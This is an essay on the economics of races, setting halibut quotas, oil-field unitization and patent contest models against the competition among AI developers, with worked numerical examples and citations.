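# Depletion Races and Winner-Take-All Races: Whether Remedies for Overfishing and Oil Drilling Could End a Race for Decisive AI Advantage

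## Two kinds of race

Until 1995, commercial halibut fishing in the Gulf of Alaska was a race. Anyone could join the fleet, and regulators limited the total catch by shortening the season. The season lasted five months in the 1970s, but by the late 1980s, according to the fish seller Fisherman's Express, it had shrunk to two openings of 24 to 48 hours each. Crews took extraordinary risks to earn a year's income in those few days, and they landed low-quality fish. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 100 good boats, or 200 at most, could have caught that year's limit of 35 million pounds by working all year at a normal pace. The fishermen had failed to agree on a ceiling for the fleet or a quota for each boat.

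On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers with the US Patent Office describing a telephone. Gray had conceived his design about two months earlier and had sketched it on 11 February. Bell sketched his own version of the transmitter only on 9 March, according to Scientific American's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1980). By then he already held the patent, which the office had granted on 7 March after a brief dispute, as Connelly recounts in *Bell's Heart On The Line*, an article for London's Science Museum. Gray got no share in it.

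Competitors in both cases hurried because someone else would otherwise get the prize first, but the prizes were different. The halibut crews drew on a shared stock of fish, which a regulator could divide among them by weight. Bell and Gray wanted the same exclusive right, which only one of them could have. Governments have ended many races like the one for halibut, and some people hope to end the race to build the most capable artificial intelligence in the same way. Whether that can work depends partly on which kind of race the AI developers (the companies and state projects building AI at or near the highest level of capability) are in.

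### Capture, open access and rent

Economists call a fishery a common-pool resource, meaning a stock that many can draw on, from which it is hard to exclude anyone, and where what one person takes is lost to the others. An oil reservoir under many farms is another example. Under open access, anyone may draw on such a resource without limit or charge. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Rights and Property Law*, distinguish open access from common property, where a defined group owns the resource and keeps outsiders away, as the "lobster gangs" of Maine do. They add that Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons wrongly treated English village pastures as open access, when they belonged to groups of villagers.

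Where nobody owns the fish in the sea, the law usually decides who owns the catch by the rule of capture, under which fish, oil or gas belongs to whoever takes it out first. Lueck and Miceli explain the rule by the cost of policing. Guarding a wild pheasant population or an underground reservoir is prohibitively expensive, while it is obvious who holds a dead pheasant or a full barrel. The drawback is that neighbours can take any oil a driller leaves in the ground. Most American oil fields developed under this rule, and *Foreword: The Evolution of Oil and Gas* dates comprehensive state regulation only to the late 1930s.

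Such haste reduces the rent, which is what a resource is worth beyond the cost of obtaining it. Suppose *x* boats in a bay together catch fish worth 20*x* − *x*² thousand dollars, and each boat costs 4 thousand dollars to run. A single owner would add boats until one more brought in only its own cost. That happens at eight boats, when the catch is worth 96 thousand dollars, the fleet costs 32 thousand to run and the rent is 64 thousand. Under open access, newcomers join as long as the average catch per boat, 20 − *x* thousand dollars, exceeds 4 thousand, so entry stops at sixteen boats. The catch is then worth 64 thousand dollars, a third less than with eight boats, and the fleet costs the same amount to run, so no rent remains.

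Economists call this loss rent dissipation. Competitors spend the surplus on beating one another, and the loss grows with the number of competitors. If three rival owners shared the invented bay, each choosing how many boats to send, they would send twelve in all and keep a rent of 48. The whole rent is lost only in the limiting case of a great many identical users. Lueck and Miceli note that users with lower costs than the rest still earn rent under open access and may therefore resist attempts to end it.

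### A flow or the whole stock

In property law, "first come, first served" can mean that the first person wins a one-time flow from a stock, or that they win the entire stock. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) bases its analysis on this difference. Lueck and Miceli illustrate it with bison. One possible rule gives each animal to whoever kills it, and another gives the living herd to whoever claims it first. Under the first rule, hunters take too many animals, as in the open-access bay. Under the second, the owner has a strong reason to keep the herd alive, but people rush to become the owner. This rush doesn't harm the herd, but it wastes the resources that claimants use to compete for ownership.

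The waste in a race for the whole stock comes largely from bad timing. In a second invented example, claiming a piece of land has a one-time cost of 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the land's yearly yield grows by 3 per cent a year. A claimant with no rivals waits until the yield reaches 5 a year, because until then the interest on the 100 is worth more than the yield. If there are identical rivals, someone claims the land as soon as doing so breaks even. This happens when the yield is only 2 a year, since an income of 2 growing at 3 per cent and discounted at 5 per cent is worth exactly 100. In Lueck and Miceli's model, with claiming cost *C*, interest rate *r* and growth rate *g*, the lone claimant moves when the yield reaches *rC* and the racers move when it reaches (*r* − *g*)*C*. In the example, the racers claim the land about thirty years too early, which wastes its whole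 surplus.

Lueck found that where capture leads to overuse, the law tends to limit who may take from the stock and to restrict the transfer of that right. Where being first wins the whole stock, the law tends to assign ownership when the claimants differ most from one another. This wastes less of the surplus, because a claimant with a large cost advantage has no close rival to race against. If everybody knows who is best placed, the others may not enter at all. Applying this approach unchanged to AI would mean settling the race early in favour of whoever leads. But Lueck's models measure only the surplus that claimants waste, and leave out any danger to bystanders during the race and anything the winner might do to the losers with the prize.

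A real case can mix the two kinds of race. The halibut regulators had already limited the total catch, which gave the fish some protection, so the crews competed by using more boats than the catch required and working frantic hours. That waste was closer to the claimants' rush than to the overfished bay. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game calls the result a "dangerous and wasteful derby". It ended in 1995, when each vessel received a quota, a fixed share of the total catch, and the season grew to eight months.

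### Why anyone compares AI developers with fishers and drillers

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", describing a problem that the halibut skippers would have recognised. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would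 do better if both held back. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied similar reasoning to states in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Oil drillers and halibut crews faced a comparable problem, which states and regulators solved through conservation acts and quotas rather than persuasion. Once a rule bound everyone at the same time, a skipper could stay in port during a storm without losing the catch to a rival. An AI developer that promises to slow down if all the others must do so appears to be asking for the same kind of rule.

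The labs may not be sincere in asking to be slowed down. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders warned of danger. Jurisdiction also differs, since the United States could bind every boat in its halibut fleet but has no such power over a Chinese developer. A more basic question is whether AI developers are competing over anything like a stock of halibut.

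### Commons tragedy, arms race or winner-take-all race

Writers have described the AI race in several ways. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety, in which each company gains speed by spending less on responsible development, and compares it with industrial pollution. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) likens the AI race to the Cold War nuclear arms race. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes the goal of the US–Chinese competition as an AI that would give the winner an advantage its rivals could not match. That description fits a winner-take-all race, in which even a small lead secures the whole prize.

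Dasdan (2025) makes the most explicit case for counting AI among the commons tragedies. The working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proposes five conditions for a "structural tragedy". Several independent actors each choose between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others. It also leaves an actor better off whatever the others do. Yet everyone would prefer universal restraint to everyone seeking an advantage, and some barrier, such as the lack of a common authority, prevents an enforceable deal. Dasdan's table lists overgrazed pastures, arms build-ups between states, bank runs, climate change and AI governance as meeting all five conditions.

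That table is too inclusive. By Dasdan's own account, a depositor in a bank run gains from withdrawing *if others might withdraw*. If everyone else leaves their money in, the depositor has no reason to run, so the third condition fails. More important for AI, none of the five conditions requires a stock. The table also includes the economist Thomas Schelling's example of ice-hockey players who skate without helmets for a slight competitive edge. A league can end that practice by making helmets compulsory. It doesn't need to cap the number of players without helmets and give each team a tradable share. Meeting Dasdan's conditions may therefore show that competitors need a common rule, but not that the rule should take the form of shares.

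Dasdan acknowledges that a winner-take-all prize is a difficulty, because an actor who expects to win may prefer the race to restraint. He gives three reasons why the tragedy of the commons still applies: an AI catastrophe would strike the winner too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and a lead may not last, since rivals can copy, steal or rediscover the technology. The catastrophe argument is the most important of these, and Dasdan concedes that it weakens if developers discount the danger or trust themselves to control it. Even then, he argues, they would waste money on duplicated research, bidding wars for staff and hardware that better algorithms might make obsolete. These costs are real, but they are the kind that Lueck's rival claimants incur before anyone owns the land, and they deplete no shared stock.

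Formal models of the AI race tend to combine a prize with a collective-action problem, in which individually sensible choices leave the whole group worse off. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models a race in which exactly one of two countries will be first to build an AI able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first and second countries receive different payoffs, both positive. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms race if the market is crowded enough, even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Both models include a shared danger, but in neither does one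 competitor's progress use up something that the others need.

A blog essay by act65 (2025), *Why AGI is not like climate change*, makes that absence its main point. Overfishing reduces its own reward by depleting the fish, and everyone can see the damage. AI capability does not run down with use, and a first mover's lead may compound. The essay is too optimistic about fisheries, since the halibut derby continued until the government divided the catch. It also acknowledges that the prize in AI may be an illusion if whoever races loses control of what they build. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, takes that doubt further, arguing that people can race even when their situation does not reward it, just as cities could compete to drag in wooden horses without knowing whether they held treasure or enemy soldiers. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* rejects the winner-takes-all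 picture as unsuited to a technology that calls for collaboration.

These labels overlap because "prisoner's dilemma" describes the competitors' incentives and "commons" describes the resource they draw on, so both can apply to the same competition. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum that separates two properties of a good: whether its owner can restrict it to particular users, and whether using it depletes it. Halibut in open water cannot be restricted to particular users, and each fish caught leaves one fewer for everyone else. A trained AI model is nearly the reverse, since its developer can keep it behind a password and copy it at little cost. First place in the race, however, can go to only one developer.

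The halibut settlement combined two remedies, and only the second depends on there being a stock to divide. The first was compulsion, a rule that bound every boat at once, and the hockey league shows that compulsion can work without a stock. The second was dividing the catch into shares. A tenth of the halibut catch is worth roughly a tenth of the whole, so a skipper who holds that share securely has little reason to race. Nobody knows whether a tenth of the lead in AI would be worth a tenth of the prize, or anything at all. If it would be worth nothing, a developer offered a share would have the same reason to race as before, and a strong reason to cheat on any limit that the others were keeping.

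## Races that deplete a shared stock

A share in a fishery is worth having only if the fishery earns more than it costs to fish, and under open access it tends not to. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon encountered this problem while surveying Prince Edward Island's fishing industry in 1951. Lobster landings had not grown for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had risen substantially, and the fishermen were poor. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fishing reflected the fact that the sea yields no economic rent.

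### The open-access result

In a larger version of the invented bay, *X* boats land a catch worth 100*X* − *X*² thousand dollars a year, and each boat costs $20,000 a year to run. The average boat's catch is worth 100 − *X* thousand dollars, so each added boat lowers every other boat's catch by $1,000. A sole owner bears that loss across the whole fleet and, as in the smaller bay, stops adding boats when one more would only pay for itself. This happens when 100 − 2*X* = 20, or at 40 boats. Their catch is worth $2.4 million a year and they cost $800,000 to run, which leaves a rent of $1.6 million.

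Now suppose nine owners share the bay, and each decides how many boats to send, taking the others' fleets as given. An owner with *x* boats earns *x*(100 − *X*) − 20*x*, and the best choice satisfies 100 − *X* − *x* = 20. Nine identical owners therefore send eight boats each, 72 in all, and together earn 576. If one of them sent a ninth boat, it would catch 27 but take 1 from each of the owner's other eight boats, a gain of 19 for a cost of 20, so nobody sends it. The ninth boat would also take 1 from each of the rivals' 64 boats, but the owner doesn't count that loss. With 72 boats already fishing, an extra one would reduce the bay's total catch by 45.

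With *n* identical owners, the fleet is 80*n*/(*n* + 1) boats, and the owners together earn 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the rent a sole owner would earn. That share is 89 per cent with two owners, 36 per cent with nine and 4 per cent with ninety-nine. If anyone may enter, a newcomer has no other boats whose catch would fall, and the fleet grows to 80 boats, which catch 1,600 and cost 1,600, leaving no rent.

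Gordon went straight to that last outcome, where the average catch per boat equals the cost of a boat. Lueck and Miceli credit Steven Cheung with completing the model in 1970 by working out what any given number of rivals would do. In Cheung's solution, each owner in effect compares the cost of a boat with a blend of the average catch and the marginal catch, which is what one more boat adds to the total. With *n* owners, the marginal catch has a weight of 1/*n* in the blend. With nine owners and 72 boats, the average catch is 28 and the marginal catch is −44, so the blend is 8/9 × 28 − 1/9 × 44 = 20, the cost of a boat. A sole owner considers only the marginal catch. As the number of owners grows, the weight on the marginal catch shrinks towards zero and the solution approaches Gordon's rule.

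No single owner can fix this by holding back. If one of the nine halved its fleet to four boats and the others did not react, its profit would fall from 64 to 48, while each rival's would rise from 64 to 96. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, calls such self-sacrifice noble but futile, because a fisher who cuts back cannot keep others out. He found the same complaint in a 1919 report on the Alaskan canneries, in which two US government biologists wrote that a canner's competitors "will thankfully accept and place in cans" any fish he spared for spawning.

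### Fewer fish, and too many boats

*The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* (Johnston 2005) explains two ways boats can lower one another's catch. Past fishing leaves fewer fish to find, and present fishing crowds the water. The stock changes each year by its natural growth minus the catch, so it holds steady only when the two are equal.

The formula for the invented bay fits the simplest biological model of this process, in which a fish population grows slowly when there are few fish to breed or when the water is nearly full, and each boat's catch is proportional to the number of fish. A fleet of *X* boats can then sustain a yearly catch of 100*X* − *X*², and the stock settles at 100 − *X* per cent of its unfished size. A sole owner with 40 boats keeps it at 60 per cent. Nine rivals reduce it to 28 per cent, and unlimited entry reduces it to 20. The largest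 sustainable catch, 2,500, would take 50 boats, but the sole owner prefers to catch slightly less because fish are cheaper to catch when they are more abundant.

Open access does not necessarily wipe out the fish, because boats leave once fish are so scarce that a boat's catch no longer covers the cost of its trips. Johnston thinks cycles of decline and recovery are more likely than extinction, and blames the worst collapses on government subsidies that kept boats fishing when they would otherwise have left. Fish stocks are in more danger when fishing is cheap. If a boat in the invented bay cost 2 instead of 20, boats would keep entering until only 2 per cent of the fish remained, and a real population that small might not recover.

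A regulator can stop the depletion by capping the total catch. Suppose the cap is 2,400, the amount a sole owner would take, and the season closes once the fleet has landed it. The stock stays at 60 per cent. Forty boats could land this catch over twelve months and share a rent of 1,600, but anyone may still join them. If a boat costs 20 a year however few days it spends at sea, newcomers arrive until there are 120 boats, each landing just enough to cover its cost, and the rent falls to zero, as it did with no cap. The fleet is then 50 per cent larger than it was with no cap, and it lands the whole catch in four months.

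| Who may fish the invented bay | Boats | Catch | Cost | Rent | Fish left, % of unfished stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sole owner | 40 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 | 60 |
| Nine rival owners | 72 | 2,016 | 1,440 | 576 | 28 |
| Anyone, without a cap | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 20 |
| Anyone, under a cap of 2,400 | 120 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 60 |

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith make the same point about real fleets in *Slowing the race to fish*: an industry-wide limit can save fish for the future, but it does not reduce the incentive to race and can even strengthen it. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, which covers groundfish off western North America, provides evidence that a cap protects the fish by itself. Stocks generally stayed within their targets where regulators followed scientific advice and enforced the total limit, even if no individual held a quota.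 The purpose of dividing the cap into shares is therefore to stop people from spending the value of the catch on getting to it first.

### The halibut derby

The Pacific halibut fleet raced hardest while its fish were becoming more plentiful. Kotlarov (2018), in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*, reports that the season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to 25 in 1980, well before the brief openings of the late 1980s. Commercial landings rose from 22 million pounds in 1977 to 74 million in 1988 because the stock recovered after the United States closed its waters to foreign fleets.

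The recovery attracted boats. Halibut fishing required little special skill, and almost any vessel would do, including open skiffs and salmon boats, so anyone could buy longline gear and join. Large crab boats also joined when crab stocks in the Bering Sea collapsed after 1980. By the mid-1980s, about 3,500 vessels were fishing for halibut.

Some of the damage was to the fish. Lines that crews lost or abandoned kept catching halibut that nobody landed, an average of 1.8 million pounds a year in the decade before quotas and 180,000 pounds a year since. In some areas the fleet also exceeded its limit, by as much as 7.6 per cent. The rest of the waste was lost revenue, because a whole year's catch arriving within days had to be frozen, and fresh halibut sells for more. British Columbia gave its halibut boats individual quotas several years before Alaska did. The share of the catch that its wholesalers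 sold fresh then rose from 42 to 94 per cent, according to Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, and fishermen's prices rose by between 22 and 34 per cent.

Alaska's regulators first tried to limit the number of boats. In the early 1980s the regional fishery council voted to admit no new boats for three years, but the Secretary of Commerce rejected the plan, partly on the advice of the White House budget office. The budget office argued that a freeze on entry would not end the race. This seems right, because the boats already in the fishery would still have competed for a shared total catch, and each could have fitted a bigger engine or set more line.

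In 1991 the council instead voted seven to four to divide the catch. It gave free shares to vessel owners and leaseholders who had landed fish at least once between 1988 and 1990. Each share is a percentage of the annual catch limit, and the fisheries agency converts it into pounds every year. The same method governs tilefish in the Gulf of Mexico, as *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* explains. Someone with 1 per cent of the tilefish quota can catch 1 per cent of the year's limit, lease that right to another vessel for the year, or sell the share.

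The prospect of free shares started another race. Fishermen expected the council to reward past catches, so newcomers joined the fleet and older skippers put off retirement. Kotlarov reports that some boats fished at a loss for years to build up a catch record. The prize was a permanent right to part of the stock, as in the rush to claim land that Lueck describes. The simple model of the bay leaves out this drawback of dividing a stock, and anyone who announces that future shares will be based on past performance should expect it.

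The first season under the new shares, in 1995, ran from 15 March to 15 November, or 245 days, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024). The shortest season since then lasted 228 days, in 2018, and the 2024 season lasted 267. (Kotlarov gives an average of 145 days after 1995, which looks like a misprint.) Formal evaluations found statistically significant falls in deaths and vessel losses over the first six years, but fishing remained dangerous, and 15 people died in the halibut and sablefish fleets between 2001 and 2015. The halibut fleet has on average landed 6 per cent less than its limit, rather than overshooting it.

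The quotas did not make halibut abundant. By Kotlarov's account, halibut biomass was near a historic low two decades later, and the fish were unusually small for their age. The change also did not benefit everyone. The first holders received a windfall worth the expected profit from all future catches, and later entrants have had to buy quota from them. Small remote ports lost landings to larger ones. By 2016 hired skippers were catching over 37 per cent of the halibut landed under one large class of quota, although the programme's designers had wanted owners to fish for themselves.

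### A test in 39 fisheries

One fishery is weak evidence, because fish prices or the weather might have changed in the same year as the rules. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) examined 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares, which are quotas held by individuals or small groups. They matched each fishery with a similar one that had not adopted catch shares, and compared the two before and after the change. In a made-up example, if one fishery's season grew from 60 days to 150 while its match's grew from 60 to 80, this method would attribute 70 of the extra days to catch shares and the other 20 to whatever affected both fisheries.

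The researchers estimated one average effect from the pooled data for the 39 comparisons and also ran a meta-analysis of the separate estimates. Both gave strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons. Distance and limits on entry mostly kept boats pushed out of one fishery from crowding into its match and shortening the season there, which could have distorted the comparison. Some doubt remains because regulators did not choose at random which fisheries would get catch shares, and because several of Alaska's largest fisheries, including pollock, had no monthly records and were left out.

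Individual fisheries varied. Some already had long seasons and changed little, and in a few the season became significantly shorter. Most of those few were for cheaper species that fishermen catch alongside more valuable ones. In New England, the cod season lengthened while the haddock season contracted, according to Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018). Its explanation is that once a quota removes the reason to race other boats for a valuable species, crews can spread out that fishing and may rush through a cheaper species to make time.

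Simple before-and-after figures are larger and less reliable. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that favours catch shares, studied 15 fisheries. Its summary, *North America's Net Gains*, gives an average season of 63 days in the year before the switch to catch shares and 245 days five years after it, but the study had no comparison group. In Peru's anchoveta fishery, the largest in the world by volume, the season went from about 50 days to more than 100 within two years of introducing quotas. Birkenbach and colleagues later examined whether longer seasons had raised prices in their 39 fisheries and found mixed evidence. Prices tended to rise where there was a good market for fresh fish, as with halibut, and fishermen elsewhere may have gained more from lower costs.

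### Oil fields

An oil reservoir is a body of porous rock that holds oil, and usually gas and water, under pressure. A well lowers the pressure around it, so oil flows towards it from every side, including from under the neighbours' land. This is why the rule of capture starts a race.

Racing to pump oil damages the reservoir. Natural gas helps push the oil up the wells, but companies let much of the gas escape when they pump as fast as possible. Once the pressure drops, they have to install pumps or inject gas or water, and some oil that slower pumping would have recovered stays in the rock permanently. A reservoir cannot replenish itself as a fish population can. In some fields, coordinated production can yield two to five times as much oil as unregulated competition.

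The rivals also drill far more wells than the field needs. A single well might drain the oil on both sides of a property line, but each company wants one on its own side because otherwise the neighbour's well would take all the oil. Like the eighty unnecessary boats in the capped bay, these surplus wells add to the cost of the oil and mainly affect who gets it.

Unitization removes both reasons for haste. The companies with drilling rights above a reservoir let one operator, usually the company with the largest holding, run it for all of them, and they divide the costs and the output by an agreed formula. The operator can place wells wherever they best suit the whole reservoir. A company receives its share even if it has no well on its land, and it no longer loses anything when oil migrates across a boundary.

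The arrangement works best when each company's share of the costs equals its share of the output. Suppose injecting water would cost 50 million dollars and bring up extra oil worth 100 million. A company with 10 per cent of both pays 5 million, receives 10 million and votes for the plan, as does every other member. If the same company bore 30 per cent of the costs, it would pay 15 million to receive 10 million and would oppose the plan, even though the field as a whole would earn twice what it spent. Matching shares also work well when circumstances change. A fall in the oil price changes which plan is best for the field, but the change is the same for every member.

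Agreeing on the percentages is the hard part, because companies know more about their own leases than their rivals do and nobody can be certain how much oil lies under each. It is harder still when a field has a cap of gas above the oil, since some members may own mostly gas and others mostly oil, and the gas has no obvious value without a pipeline to sell it through. Companies in such fields have often settled for separate shares in oil and gas, which at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska led to continuing conflict over how to run the field. Other negotiations lasted for years while the damage went on. As late as 1975, only 38 per cent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 per cent of Texas's came from units that covered a whole reservoir, although everyone in the industry could see the losses from operating without them.

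### What lets shares work

Six conditions help shares work in these cases, and they may or may not hold for AI developers. The most obvious is that the output, whether oil or halibut, can be divided by quantity without losing its value.

Restraint must also leave more for those who restrain themselves. When the fleet in the invented bay falls from 80 boats to 40, both the stock and the catch grow, and someone with a tenth of the quota goes from earning nothing to earning 160. Without the quota, that gain would attract newcomers until it was gone. Some economists doubted that quotas would be enough to make fishermen care about the stock, because a quota is a right to catch fish, not ownership of the fish in the sea. Kotlarov cites more recent studies that found little direct evidence of the neglect these economists had predicted.

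Depletion races run in repeated rounds. The halibut season opens each spring with a new limit, so a regulator who set last year's limit too high can lower it, and a skipper who had a bad year gets another chance. Oil units often run for twenty years or more. A quota holder who cheats also risks losing income from future rounds.

A small breach gains the cheater little and does little harm to the others. If a poacher adds a forty-first boat to the well-run bay, it earns 39 after costs and takes 1 from each of the other forty, so the bay's total rent falls from 1,600 to 1,599. Ten poachers would reduce it to 1,500. The regulator has time to find and remove the extra boats before they do serious harm, and honest owners don't need to start racing again as soon as they suspect cheating. Real limits have stayed in place after worse breaches, including the overshoots of the derby years.

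Halibut quotas also depend on being able to count the catch. The fish have no value until they come ashore, where the agency requires advance notice of landings, licenses the buyers and deducts each delivery from the holder's account in an electronic ledger. Deaths at sea are harder to count. Undersized halibut that die after crews throw them back make up an estimated 18 per cent of all halibut deaths from fishing in British Columbia, a figure available only because monitors there cover every catch. Oil is much harder to measure in the ground than in a barrel, so companies argue for a long time about their shares before anyone starts to pump.

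Finally, an authority can impose rules on the users. Many Alaskan fishermen opposed quotas, but the programme went ahead because a council could outvote them and a federal agency could enforce the result. Oil companies that had to agree voluntarily often failed to. The authority can also span a border. Canada and the United States signed a halibut convention in 1923, which Wilson, Stewart and Hicks of the International Pacific Halibut Commission describe as the first international agreement for joint management of a marine fishery. The commission still sets the annual limits for both countries, but it does not police the boats. Since 1981 each country's halibut fleet has kept to its own waters, where its own government decides who may fish and enforces those rules.

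## Patent races and other contests for a single prize

Economists call a competition like the one between Bell and Gray a contest. Each competitor spends money or effort to raise its chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not recover what they spent. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, also counts election campaigns, lawsuits, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games as contests. A model of a contest needs a rule that sets each competitor's chance of winning based on everyone's efforts, and two such rules matter for AI.

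### Buying a chance of winning

The standard rule takes a competitor's own effort, raised to a power, and divides it by the sum of everyone's efforts raised to the same power. If three firms spend *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ and the power is *a*, the first firm wins with probability

*x*₁ᵃ / (*x*₁ᵃ + *x*₂ᵃ + *x*₃ᵃ).

At a power of 0, each firm has a one-in-three chance whatever it spends. At a power of 1, a firm's chance equals its share of the total spending. Higher powers increase the advantage of outspending a rival. At a power of 2, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins four times out of five.

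Suppose the prize is worth 90 million dollars, the power is 1, and each of the three firms spends 20 million. Each then has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 30 million, and expects a profit of 10 million. A firm that raised its spending to 30 million would have a three-in-seven chance, worth 38.6 million, but its expected profit would fall to 8.6 million. Cutting its spending to 10 million would reduce its expected profit to 8 million. So no firm wants to change its spending, and together they spend 60 million, two thirds of the prize. If each had spent only 1 million, their chances would have been the same and they would have kept 87 million between them.

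In general, *n* identical firms together spend a fraction *a*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, where *a* is the power. Each firm spends less as more rivals join, but the total rises. At a power of 1, it rises from half the prize with two firms to nine tenths with ten. The total also rises with the power. The three firms would together spend 30 million at a power of 0.5 and the whole 90 million at 1.5.

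Corchón notes that the same formula can describe the fraction of a prize each competitor receives, instead of the chance of winning it all. By that interpretation, the halibut derby was also a contest until quotas made each skipper's share independent of effort. People can therefore race wastefully even for a prize that is easy to divide.

### Decisiveness

In a race to build something, a lead in time may be easier to picture than a share of spending. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing AI labs in which a lab that arrives *t* months before a rival is e^(κ*t*) times as likely as that rival to win the prize. The constant e is about 2.718, and κ (kappa) measures decisiveness, or how strongly a given lead raises the chance of winning. Only the gaps between arrival times matter, so if every lab arrived a month sooner, their chances would not change.

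When κ = 0, the contest is a lottery in which speed has no effect, and as κ grows it approaches a winner-take-all race. The table applies the formula to a lab with two rivals that are level with each other.

| κ per month | A month's lead multiplies the odds by | Chance of winning with a month's lead | Chance with a year's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.075 | 1.08 | 35% | 55% |
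| 0.15 | 1.16 | 37% | 75% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 58% | over 99% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% | over 99% |

Gan uses a value of 0.075, at which a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. An intermediate value like this suits a market in which arriving first helps but customers can later switch to a better model. Gan did not measure the value, but assumed that three racing labs would put half their computing power into making AI more capable and calculated how decisive the contest must be for that choice to be in their interest.

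Decisiveness determines how much a firm will pay to save a month. When three labs are level, each month of a small lead raises a lab's chance of winning by about 2κ/9, or 1.7 percentage points at Gan's value. If the prize were worth 90 billion dollars, a month would be worth 1.5 billion to the lab that gained it, and its rivals would together lose the same amount. Doubling the decisiveness would double the value of a month, even with the same prize.

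The effect on speed can be large. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and includes a risk of catastrophe that the labs share. With κ at 0.075, racing labs take 18 months to get through this period. Halving κ lengthens it to about 29 months, and doubling κ shortens it to less than 15.

### Why firms overspend on research

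In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury published an early mathematical model of a patent race. Each firm decides once how much to invest, and a larger investment makes an early discovery more likely. If a firm's chance of making the discovery in any week is proportional to its investment, its chance of being first equals its share of the total investment. This is the standard contest formula with a power of 1. Loury's firms invest too much because each counts the whole patent as its potential gain, even though a rival might have made the same discovery shortly afterwards.

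*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) shows that this result depends on the loser getting nothing. In one numerical example, two firms pursue the same invention, and only the winner profits. Each works almost twice as hard as it would if the two planned their research together. The discovery takes three years on average instead of nearly six, and racing costs the firms 12 per cent of what the project could have been worth to them. That is much less than the two thirds lost in the simple contest, partly because some of the spending brings the invention sooner as well as improving a firm's chance of owning it.

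In Doraszelski's other example, the loser can copy the invention immediately at no cost. Each firm does little more than half the work that would be best for the pair, since each would like the other to pay for the research. The invention takes about seven years on average, compared with about four if the firms chose jointly. Between these extremes, firms overinvest if losing is worse than remaining in an undecided race, and underinvest if losing is better. Patents give imperfect protection in practice, so research races are not necessarily too fast.

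### When a laggard gives up

In Loury's model, firms invest once and then wait. In papers from 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied firms that can see each other's progress and respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) place these papers among the models that explain how laggards become discouraged and how they sometimes leapfrog the leader.

A hypothetical race shows where the discouragement comes from. Two firms compete for a $90 million prize, which goes to the first to win two rounds. Each firm's chance of winning a round equals its share of that round's spending. If each firm wins one round, the last round decides the whole prize. Each firm then spends $22.5 million and expects a profit of $22.5 million.

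Now suppose one firm leads by one round to nil. The leader gets 90 million if it wins the next round and a tied position worth 22.5 million if it loses, so the round is worth 67.5 million to it. The round is worth only 22.5 million to the follower, because winning would only tie the contest and leave another round to fight. The leader therefore spends 12.7 million and the follower 4.2 million, and the leader wins the round three times out of four. Each firm spent 14.8 million on the opening round, so the follower has cut its spending by more than 70 per cent after losing. The leader also spends less because its rival is weaker. If the follower draws level, each firm raises its spending to 22.5 million.

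In this example, firms spend less when one has a clear lead and most heavily when they are level near the finish. A lead reduces spending only if the follower knows it is behind and has no cheap way to jump ahead. A follower that overestimates its position will keep spending, as will one that expects a single breakthrough to put it in front.

### What a patent race wastes, and what it leaves intact

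Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, would object to a sharp line between patents and fish. His definition of a common-pool asset covers any valuable, unowned asset that goes to the first taker, including lobsters, frontier farms and ideas. He is right that the costs of racing are similar. Rival inventors duplicate one another's experiments, just as the halibut fleet had far more boats than it needed, and they spend extra to finish before the invention is worth having.

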